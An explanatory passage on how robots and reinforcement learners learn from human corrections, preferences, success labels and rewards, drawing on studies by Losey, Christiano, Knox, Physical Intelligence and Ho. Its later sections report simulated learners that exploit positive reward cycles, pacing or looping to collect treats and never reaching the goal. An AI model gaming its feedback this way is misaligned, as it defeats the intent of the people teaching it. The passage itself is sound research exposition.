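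| Feature | Planned | Wanted | Change | Old weight | New weight, all at once | New weight, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uprightness of the cup | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both rules teach the arm to stay lower. The first also teaches it that an upright cup matters less, and the person may have to undo this with another push. The second rule goes wrong if the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. If closeness had risen by 0.2 and uprightness had fallen by 0.3, the robot would have lowered the weight on uprightness to 0.45 and learned nothing about the table.

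In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, an artificial teacher tried to lower the cup but tended to pull it towards its own body by mistake. The teacher had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps under the first rule and 3.56 under the second. With a teacher that made no such mistakes, the two rules did equally well.

Twelve people then corrected a real arm with seven joints, with mixed results. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it kept the angle closer to correct but learned the height less accurately. Participants spent about as much time and force on corrections under either rule, but with one-at-a-time updates they reported less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned. An earlier study with ten people gave much clearer evidence for having the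 robot learn from pushes at all. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person than an arm that yielded and then returned to its old path. Participants rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other arm, but did not find it more predictable.

### Advice about objects

People who explain a task in words usually mention objects and leave out the details that a computer needs. A player might say that Mario, the video game hero, should jump on enemies, but not how many blocks away the enemy should be or how fast Mario should be running. *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) uses such remarks by attaching one piece of advice to a kind of object. The advice names an action, so it is not purely a judgement of states, but like a feature, it can apply in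 many states at once.

The learner keeps a separate table of values for each kind of object, with an entry for each position relative to Mario. When it meets a coin in a new position, it follows the advice a fixed number of times and records the rewards. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, give the example of 25 tries for a coin up and to the right, and another 25 for a coin down and to the left. After that, the learner drops the advice for that position and relies on its recorded values. The teacher makes the advice too general on purpose, and the learner uses experience to narrow it to the positions where it works.

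One agent received advice to jump right when it met a Goomba, a walking enemy. It learned that this worked when the Goomba was to Mario's right and neither too near nor too far, but was a bad idea when the Goomba was overhead. After 400 trials, agents with the best advice from any participant fell into chasms about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for agents with no advice. Agents given deliberately bad advice also ended at 34%, so they had recovered from it. Advice from an average teacher may help less than the best advice did. The method also needs a game that supplies its own rewards, because without them the agent could not learn where the advice fails.

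### Questions about features

A robot can also ask which features matter. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question for a robot that learns from demonstrations. In a label question, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration question, it sets up a new situation and asks the person to show what to do. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether an object's colour matters. If the answer to a label question is "no", the robot still has to work out which part of its movement was wrong, whereas the answer to a feature question can directly change its model of the task.

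To find out what people ask, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 people learn four tasks from short videos. The tasks were abstract versions of everyday jobs. For example, stacking coloured circles stood in for making a sandwich. Each participant asked about 41 questions, and 82% of these were about features. Participants asked whether a feature mattered at all ("Does the way in which I grasp this matter?"), whether it had to have a certain value, or whether it could have a different one. Only 14% of the questions were requests to judge an action or a performance, and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

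The 82% includes questions about how to move as well as questions about the state of the objects, because Cakmak and Thomaz counted every question that asked about an aspect of the task in general terms. Even so, people who need to learn a task quickly seem to look for what matters in it, and seldom ask to have an attempt judged. In a second experiment, people taught a humanoid robot that asked all three kinds of question. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of the participants called feature questions the smartest, although Cakmak and Thomaz found label questions the easiest to answer.

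A robot can combine the two by naming a feature and then asking for a demonstration. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as a laptop on the table, before the person shows it what to do. In the comparison condition, the arm only acts out what it has learned so far, so the person has to spot the problem.

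### Preferring one state to another

Giving a state a score is hard, and people may find it easier to say which of two states they prefer. Metz and colleagues classify such comparisons as relative feedback and note that they can be about states or features as well as actions. For example, a household robot's owner might prefer today's cushion arrangement to yesterday's, or blue cushions to green ones in general.

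A preference between states doesn't specify which actions lead to the better state, or whether that state is good in itself or only a good place to continue from. If the dog's owner prefers the top-left tile to the start tile, it is surely because the top-left tile is nearer the house, but a dog that treats that tile as good in itself could walk there and stay.

Preferences also don't show how much better one state is than another. Suppose the owner ranks the house above the path and the path above the garden, and the fallen branch blocks the top row, so every way home crosses at least two garden tiles. If reaching the house is worth 10, a path tile 0 and a garden tile −1, going home earns 8 and the dog should cross the garden. If a garden tile is worth −6 instead, going home earns −2 and the dog should stay on the path. Both sets of numbers fit the owner's ranking. To choose between them,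 the dog would need scores, or to see what its owner does when the path is blocked.

### When the robot lacks the feature

A robot can only change the weights of features it already computes, and Losey and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the right ones. Suppose a person pushes an arm away from a laptop, but the arm has features only for its height above the table and its distance from the person. It will attribute the push to whichever of these changed. Updating one feature at a time does not help, because the rule always picks one of the known features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that even a method that tracks its own uncertainty fails here, because it compares its possible explanations with each other without checking whether any of them is correct.

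Language models can add the missing feature, since a spoken remark often names it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits a robot's list of features after each remark. Suppose an arm is carrying coffee over a laptop and the laptop's owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the existing features cover the remark. If they do not, it proposes a new one, such as the distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it. It then infers the purpose behind the remark and broadens the feature to match, so that the arm also avoids phones and other electronics. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The robot learns from demonstrations how much each feature on the edited list matters.

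The researchers tested FLEX on a simulated grid, in seven scenarios that called for different combinations of these edits. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 the best, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored 0.59 when the task required broadening one. When the same language model was asked to rewrite the whole list at once, its scores varied from 0.64 to 0.99. In another test, 12 people typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, five in a row for each system. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than a system that only added features and one that only removed them. The experimenters told them which preference to teach, so the test did not include the odd or private preferences that people have at home.

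The method is weakest on such preferences because it fills the gaps in a remark with common sense. An owner who says "keep away from my laptop" may be worried about spills, or may want the robot not to block the screen. In the second case, broadening the feature to all electronics is a mistake, and the robot will repeat it in every room. FLEX also ignores remarks about degree. If the owner says "stay even further away", the system does not raise the feature's weight, because the feature is already on the list.

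Teaching agents in words was already difficult before language models. Krening and colleagues note that different people use different words for the same thing and mix advice with background information that no agent can act on. Participants in Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment often avoided this problem by using their hands. On average, 62% of a participant's questions involved handling the objects or gesturing at them. One participant held a block upright to show what they meant when asking whether it could be lowered without tilting. A robot with an arm can also communicate this way, unlike a program that receives only typed remarks.

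### Good states reached in bad ways

A teacher who judges only the final state will approve whether the robot set a bowl down gently or dropped it without breaking it, because the bowl looks the same on the table. Judging every state along the way avoids much of this problem. Losey and colleagues' method sums each feature over the whole trajectory, so tilting a cup partway through lowers the score even if the cup arrives upright. Similarly, the dog that cuts across the garden is in a bad state for at least one step, even if the owner approves of where it ends up.

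Some tasks consist of the movement itself. One of Cakmak and Thomaz's tasks imitates salting food. The learner picks up a block, lowers and raises it over a container, and returns it to where it started on the table. A description of the final state therefore can't distinguish a good performance from doing nothing.

Thomaz built this distinction into Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learns tasks from spoken instructions. Leonardo compares the world before and after each action and treats any change as the goal. When it repeats the task, it skips the action if the goal already holds, and otherwise keeps trying until it succeeds. If nothing changed, it treats performing the action as the goal and performs it once, whatever the state of the world. It applies the same test to whole tasks, so if a second action undoes the first, leaving no overall change, it treats performing the task as the goal.

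This works for the salt but not for the bowl. Dropping the bowl changes the world in the same way as setting it down, so Leonardo would record the same goal for both. A teacher who also wants the bowl handled gently has to convey that separately, by judging the movement.

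## The case for judging the whole task

A teacher who watches a robot drop a bowl can mark the whole attempt down without saying which moment was wrong. People can often recognise a good performance even when they cannot name the steps that produce it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They did not know how to write a reward function for a backflip, and nobody could easily have demonstrated one by controlling the robot's joints. Instead, they chose the better video clip in each of about 900 pairs, which took less than an hour.

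A learner judged on results may also find better steps than its teacher knows. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that practised plugging in an Ethernet cable. Half of its final attempts were faster than any demonstration people had given by remote control. Its median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for the people and 228 for the same robot before it practised. In the method, explained in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and a success earns a reward of 1. Because the discount factor is below 1, an early success is worth more than a late one, so the robot learns to work faster without anyone showing it how. People could also take over when the robot got stuck, so the labels were not its only help.

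### From a choice between clips to a reward function

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Their method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can, as predicted by a neural network called the reward predictor. In the second, a program shows a person pairs of clips from recordings of the agent, and the person picks the better one, calls them equally good or says that they cannot be compared. In the third, training adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the choices so far. As the agent's behaviour changes, it supplies new clips to judge.

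The predictor gives each step a reward, and the total for a clip, R, is the sum over its steps. The method assumes that a person is more likely to choose the clip with the higher total:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

In this logistic model, only the difference between the totals matters. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

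Suppose the cartoon dog's owner compares two complete walks. Walk A follows the path (up, up, right, right), and walk B crosses the flowers on the middle tile (up, right, up, right). The predictor stores a separate number for each move from each tile. At first, these numbers total 2 for walk A and 3 for walk B, so the predictor gives the owner a 27% chance of choosing A. The owner chooses A, so the error is 1 − 0.27, or 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the predictor adds 0.37 to the number for every move in A and subtracts 0.37 from the number for every move in B.

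| Move | Walk | Predicted reward before | Predicted reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from the start tile | Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Up from the middle-left tile | A | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Right from the top-left tile | A | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Right from the middle-left tile, into the flowers | B | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Up from the middle tile, out of the flowers | B | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Right from the top-middle tile, to the house | Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

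The totals are now about 2.73 and 2.27, and the probability of choosing A has risen to 61%. The two moves the walks share have not changed, because the addition and the subtraction cancel out. But the move out of the flowers, which an owner judging single actions would have praised, has lost as much as the move into them. The move out can recover if the owner later prefers a clip in which the dog leaves the garden to one in which it stays.

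The full method has some protection against bad answers. It assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so one mistake does not cause a large change. It also averages several predictors and selects for comparison the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagree most, although in some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

### Clips of one or two seconds

Raters in these experiments compared clips of one to two seconds, so they were judging segments rather than finished tasks. An average comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds, and each experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. Earlier work by Akrour and others had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

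In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that received the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the raters favoured any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat a standard learner trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People also had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

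The researchers also tested single frames instead of clips, but only on the robotics tasks. The agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons, and the researchers concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to give the same results. A program with access to the real reward made the comparisons, so the test measures how much a comparison teaches the agent, not how hard it is for a person to make.

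Christiano and colleagues report that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states. Raters spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, but for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips taught the agent more per clip but less per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest clips for which rating time was proportional to length. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues instead that comparisons of single states can be easy to collect and give a richer training signal. This depends on whether a single frame shows what matters. For example, one frame of a running robot doesn't show how fast it is going.

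### What a choice between clips expresses

The logistic model above assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected within it, its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how close the behaviour came to the best available. They call the shortfall regret. If V*(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from state s, and each action has a predictable effect, then:

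regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

Suppose each move gives the dog a reward of −1 and the walk ends at the house. In one clip, the dog walks up the path from the start tile to the top-left tile, and in the other it walks back down. Both clips contain two moves, so both have a partial return of −2, and under the first reading the owner is equally likely to choose either. The house is four moves from the start tile and two from the top-left tile. The regret of walking up is therefore −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the regret of walking back is −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. If we replace partial return with negative regret in the logistic model, the owner has a 98% chance of choosing the clip of the dog walking towards the house.

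The two readings, partial return and regret, can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so its partial return is lower. But regret favours the second clip, because its car is safe while the first is about to crash.

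Partial return has a further problem when episodes can end at different times. If the dog gained 1 point for every move instead of losing 1, the totals of two equally long clips would rise by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them would not change. But the best behaviour would reverse, because the dog would now gain by never going home. Knox and colleagues found that learning failed badly in their grid worlds unless they corrected for this. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes.

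To see which reading fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, where each move earned or lost money. They then collected 1,812 choices that 50 people made between clips. The partial return model had an average prediction error of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. These errors are roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 54% and 57%, so regret fitted better but neither model predicted individual choices well. Both models produced nearly optimal driving with large sets of choices, but the regret model did so more often with small sets.

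The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a teacher need not know the best steps. A person who has never imagined a faster way to plug in a cable cannot judge how far a clip falls short of it. However, Knox and colleagues designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to work out, and the regret model still fitted better. People may only need a rough sense of whether the van's position has improved.

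Misreading such choices does less harm than one might expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), examines what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The predictor then learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and the agent treats this as its reward. If the estimates are exact, the best action in every state gets a reward of 0 and all others get negative rewards, so the agent still learns the right behaviour. This helps explain why the 2017 method works even if it describes people poorly.

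The dispute also matters less when raters compare complete attempts. If both attempts start in the same state and run to the end, and actions have predictable effects, the two readings predict the same choice. Much of the ambiguity therefore comes from cutting a task into clips, which Christiano and colleagues did to save the raters' time.

### One label for a robot's whole attempt

Robots in the real world do not receive rewards automatically, so a person, a hand-written check or a learned model has to judge each attempt (*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, 2026). Physical Intelligence uses such judgements to improve vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's RECAP method, which needs only one success label per episode and can also use human corrections.

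RECAP gives the robot −1 for every step before the last, 0 for the last step of a success and a large penalty for the last step of a failure. A second network, the value function, learns from the recorded episodes to predict the total reward still to come. In an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The program can then work out an advantage for any short stretch of behaviour:

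advantage = rewards during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a robot making espresso. The robot struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into the machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle much earlier. Suppose that before the grasp the value function predicts 400 more steps, and the grasp takes 50. After a good grasp it predicts 350, so the advantage is −50 − 350 + 400 = 0. After a bad one it predicts 700, so the advantage is −50 − 700 + 400 = −350. The bad grasp therefore gets a low advantage, even though the problem only becomes obvious later, at the machine.

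The program marks each action's advantage as positive or negative and trains the robot on all of them, with the marks attached. When the robot is working, the program prompts it for positive actions. An operator can also take over by remote control to correct a mistake, and RECAP marks these corrections as positive whatever the value function predicts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) follows the same rule for a humanoid robot in shops. The rule assumes that operators always correct well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that corrections vary in quality and do little to improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. They use corrections for large mistakes and leave the finer details to practice.

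On espresso making and varied laundry, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Two other tests used the labels without corrections. In the first, a robot practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, and its successes per hour rose by 50%. In the second, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position from which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

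Labels for whole episodes can also be more detailed than success or failure. For *π0.7* (2026), a later model, annotators scored the quality of each episode from 1 to 5 and marked segments that contained mistakes. The model learned to associate these labels with different ways of acting, so a user can ask it for high quality and no mistakes.

Comparisons of whole attempts are useful for failures, which are hard to score step by step. In a successful demonstration, a program can label progress as rising steadily from 0 to 1, but in a failed attempt progress may rise and fall several times. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories, including many failures. The model learned to score progress in successful demonstrations and to pick the better of two attempts. The comparisons needed no new human labels because a program could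 often label the better attempt, for example by pairing a failure with a successful demonstration of the same task. In tests on real robots, policies that used this model had success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternatives.

### Sparse labels, lucky successes and innocent steps

One label for a long attempt carries very little information. Physical Intelligence's robot has up to 600 seconds to assemble a box and receives 50 commands a second, so one label can cover 30,000 commands. A choice between two attempts conveys at most one bit, and Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparisons "just a very limited way to give feedback". Success labels are least useful to a robot that always fails, since every attempt gets the same label. RECAP therefore starts with a robot that has already learned from demonstrations and succeeds some of the time. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that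 RECAP finds new solutions mainly through chance variation and human intervention, so their results are better evidence that whole-task labels can refine a skill than that they can teach one from scratch.

Luck can make a label misleading. If a dropped bowl doesn't break, the attempt may count as a success, and a robot that copies every step of its successes will copy the drop. A value function reduces this risk by learning from many episodes. If most bowls dropped from that height break, the predicted value falls at the drop, even in attempts where the bowl survives. This works only if the recordings contain enough similar drops. Engineers can also check for false progress between rounds of practice because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, RECAP changes the robot's policy only after each batch of attempts.

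People can make the same mistake in their judgements. Knox and colleagues give the example of a winning lottery ticket, which was a bad purchase with a good result. Buying it scores well under partial return but not under the full regret model, which averages over chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how researchers train them and ask the question.

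Judging the whole task can penalise innocent steps, as it did on the dog's walk, where the move out of the flowers lost as much as the move into them. Conversely, a robot that copies a whole successful attempt also copies its clumsy moves. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, compared such copying with methods that train a critic to grade single actions. All the methods helped when the robot practised on enough different tasks, but those with a critic helped it improve much more on tasks it had not practised. Much of the benefit of a whole-task label therefore depends on how well the learner divides the credit or blame among the steps.

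No method can correctly work out how much each step contributed to the outcome if the recordings never separate the steps. If a robot grips a cup too hard only when it also tilts it, and tilts it only when it grips too hard, no one can tell from success labels which of the two makes it spill. A person watching might see the cause at once. Some developers therefore add information about individual steps. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), for example, trains a reward model to predict whether an attempt succeeds, which actions are associated with a failure, and whether the robot recovers.

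## What people mean when they reward or punish

When a dog gets a biscuit for walking up a path, the biscuit can mean at least three things. It may be a reward, in which case the dog should collect as many as it can. It may mean that the move was right. Or it may mean that the owner likes to see the dog on that tile of the path, whichever way it is heading. A programmer has to choose one of these interpretations before an agent can learn from the feedback, and the wrong choice can produce an agent that never reaches its destination.

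### Payment or message

A reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as payment. If f₀ is the feedback for its present action and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for later ones, the value of action a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + the largest expected value of (γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …)

The learner takes the action with the highest value.

An action-signalling learner assumes that the owner has a target policy, π*, and uses the feedback to work out what it is. Ho and colleagues wrote this learner in 2019 as a calculation of probabilities:

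P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

P(π*) is the probability the learner assigns to π* being the target policy before any feedback. Each later term is the probability that the owner would give that piece of feedback if π* were the target. For feedback f between −1 and +1, this probability is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matches π*, and to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2f)) if it does not. In each state, the learner takes the action most likely to be the owner's choice.

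On the start tile the dog can only go up or right, so each action starts with a 50% probability of being correct. If the owner praises the dog for going up, and praise counts as 0.5, the probability that "up" is correct rises to 73%. Praising it again for going up raises the probability to 88%. Feedback of 0 doesn't change the probability, and neither do any rewards the dog might collect later.

The two learners behave identically if the task is a single choice, such as pressing one of several levers. An experiment can distinguish them only if the task has several steps and the learner can go back and repeat some of them.

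### A loop that pays better than going home

Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. The proper route home earns 4. But the dog can also loop back to the start by going up twice, right once, down through two garden tiles, and then left. The table compares the owner's feedback for this loop with two other ways of rewarding the same moves.

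| Move | Right or wrong | Results only | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the middle-left tile | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Up, to the top-left tile | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right, to the top-middle tile | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Down, into the garden | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Down, to another garden tile | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Left, back to the start | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total for the loop | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total for the proper route home | +4 | +1 | +4 |

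Under the "right or wrong" schedule, the loop is a positive reward cycle because the dog returns to where it began with a net gain. If the dog knows that the day ends after ten moves, it can do one lap and then go home, earning 6 instead of 4. If there is no limit, its best strategy is never to go home. Discounting doesn't necessarily prevent this. With γ at 0.9, going straight home is worth 3.44, while repeating the loop forever is worth 4.09. A shorter loop, which cuts back to the path through the middle tile, earns the same 2 points in four moves instead of six.

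The action-signalling learner has no trouble with this schedule because the feedback identifies the right move on every tile, but it struggles with the "results only" schedule, in which the owner rewards arrival at the house and punishes each step into the garden. A reward-maximizing learner can learn from that feedback, but an action-signalling learner gets too little information from it. Punishment for stepping into the garden shows that "up" is correct on the start tile, but on the next two tiles nothing shows the dog whether to go on or turn back.

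An owner can break a cycle by giving smaller rewards along the way or larger punishments for wrong moves, but both take planning. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues explain why in *Social is special* (2017), using the example of a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. Stepping away from the button also becomes valuable, because the pigeon can then earn more food by stepping back towards it. The trainer therefore has to punish every kind of retreat, and the number of punishments grows with the size of the task.

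### Paying for progress

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to give intermediate rewards without creating such cycles. The trainer gives each state a score, Φ, and rewards each move with the new state's score minus the old state's score. In the last column of the table, the path tiles score 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order from the start, the house scores 4 and every garden tile scores −1.

With γ at 1, a loop through states A, B and C earns:

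(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is 0 for any scores and any length of loop. (If γ is below 1, the rule multiplies the new state's score by γ before subtracting the old one.) When the dog walks back down the path, it loses exactly as much reward as it gained by walking up.

The same cancellation means that every route from the start to the house earns 4, including the one through the flowers. Rewards of this kind can help a learner reach its goal faster, but it cannot learn from them which complete route is best. An owner who cares about the flowers needs a separate penalty, such as −1 for each step into the garden. The loop then earns −2, a walk home across the middle tile earns 3, and the path still earns 4.

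Few owners would think of this scheme unprompted, because it requires them to punish a dog by exactly the right amount for walking the wrong way along a permitted path. An owner who judges the tiles, by contrast, rewards the dog each time it steps onto a permitted one. The dog can then earn a reward with every step by pacing up and down the path.

### What people gave the dog

In 2015 Ho and colleagues used positive reward cycles to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. They asked 39 online workers to help train 24 dogs to reach the house by the path and keep out of the garden. Each dog made a single move, and together the moves covered every combination of tile and direction. After each move, participants chose a response on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The moves came in random order, except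 that no dog started where the previous one had stopped, so that they did not look like a continuous walk.

Over the six moves of the long loop, 36 of the 39 people gave a net reward, and the average total was +1.20. A belief that dogs ignore future treats does not explain this, since about nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. A strict judge of right and wrong would give that same pattern of feedback on the loop.

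A statistical grouping of the responses produced two main groups of 17 people each. One group gave action feedback, rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. The other did what Ho and colleagues call state training, rewarding any move onto a permitted tile, even one that took the dog further from the house. The remaining five were mixed, and only one of them gave the kind of feedback that suits a reward-maximizing learner. Most of the state trainers had understood the task, since 12 of the 17 mentioned going to the house when they described it beforehand. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest, or assumed the dog could already tell path from garden.

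People with the same instructions and the same slider divided between judging actions and judging states. The exact split depends on how the responses are grouped. When Ho and colleagues reanalysed the same responses in 2019 with a different measure of similarity, they found 15 action trainers, 16 state trainers and eight others. Either way, a learner that treats every reward as approval of its last action will misread many teachers. For example, it would conclude from a state trainer's praise that walking back down the path is correct.

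The 2019 paper also tested whether the mixture of treats and words on the slider had confused people. Forty new participants used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and 40 others used harsh scolding, scolding, praise and strong praise. In a broader test that looked for any of five loops, 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second produced a positive reward cycle, so people apparently use the two kinds of feedback in much the same way.

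### Fewer biscuits for a trained dog

Judging 24 separate dogs is an unusual way to teach, so in a second experiment Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight days. The dog's moves were scripted, but participants believed it was responding to them. It improved over the first five days, walked home perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the long loop on the eighth. Twenty-four of the 37 still gave the loop a net reward, though the average fell to +0.67. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but remained positive.

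In 2019 Ho and colleagues repeated this with 41 people and a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average reward for the loop was then +0.19, not significantly different from zero. The researchers argue that anyone deliberately managing incentives could easily have pushed it below zero, and that other loops may still have earned a positive total reward. Their argument is reasonable, but the decline is also a problem for the message reading. "Up" is as correct on the twelfth day as on the second, so a teacher who only labels moves as right or wrong has no reason to praise it less.

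In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people praised a step after watching a dog that performed badly and punished the same step after watching one that performed better. This suggests that trainers compare an action with what the learner usually does. Such comparison could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, though tiredness could too. Tiredness less easily explains a change from praise to punishment. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer who makes this comparison can praise a good action less as the learner adopts it, and respond more strongly to larger improvements.

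The idea that people judge a move against the learner's habits explains the shrinking rewards better than it explains the loops. If a move's effects are predictable and γ is 1, its advantage equals its immediate reward plus the change in V, the value of the state under the dog's current policy. As long as the policy stays fixed, the changes in V add up to zero around a loop, as the changes in score do. An owner who gave exact advantages would therefore give the loop a negative total, because the dog tramples two garden tiles along the way, but most participants gave it a positive total.

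### Learners that exploited their teachers

Experiments with scripted dogs don't show whether people would change their approach if a dog began walking in circles for treats. Ho and colleagues tested this in 2019 in three experiments, each with 180 people, using a learner that actually learned. Participants trained it for ten days, and each day ended when it reached the house or had taken ten steps.

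Each participant taught one of six learners. Of the four reward-maximizing learners, two were model-free and formed habits by trial and error. The other two were model-based and planned ahead using a full map of where every move led. In each pair, one learner initially gave untried moves a value of zero, and the other gave them a positive value. The last two learners were action-signalling. One initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, while the other included only policies that would make sense if each tile had a fixed value of −1, 0 or +1.

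Participants taught all six learners to keep to the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably learned to enter the house as well. The reward-maximizing learners tended to stay outside and collect more treats. This failure came from the way people rewarded them, because simulated teachers who rewarded arrival and punished wrong moves taught all six learners the task in the time available.

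People reduced their rewards for intermediate steps no more for learners that exploited those rewards than for learners that did not. In the first experiment, they even gave slightly larger rewards to the model-based learners, which exploited them best. Model-based learners were also harder to teach than model-free ones, which sometimes took the proper route only because they had not found a more profitable one.

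The second experiment removed the learners' random moves, in case these had hidden what was going wrong in the first. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on a white carpet. Neither change made people better at teaching reward-maximizing learners. One limitation is that nobody told participants how their learner worked, and ten short days may not be long enough to find out. The experiments show how people teach by default, which is what matters for a machine that strangers will train without instructions.

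The habit may make sense among people. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she will stop when he leaves the room, but if she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she may carry on without him and find new ways to share. She can also infer the purpose of the praised action, which a list of correct actions does not reveal. Learning this way requires reasoning about the teacher's goals. The action-signalling learner on the grid does this only partly, because it infers which moves its owner wants but not why.

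### Learners that ignore the future

A simpler remedy is to make the learner favour immediate human rewards over later ones. According to Ho and colleagues, Knox and Stone reported in 2015 that such agents avoid cycles of several steps but cannot usefully generalize to future actions. In the example above, the dog on the top-middle tile can enter the house for 1 point or step into the garden for −1 and take the short loop. The loop is worth more than entering the house only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.74.

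State trainers are harder to guard against. Suppose the owner gives praise worth 0.5 for every path tile and a biscuit worth 1 for the house. Pacing up and down the path is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ), which is more than going home is worth whenever γ is above 0.5. If the house earns no more than a path tile, pacing is worth more for every γ above 0. Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to loop, but it also removes any reason to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, so the teacher has to point out every such step.

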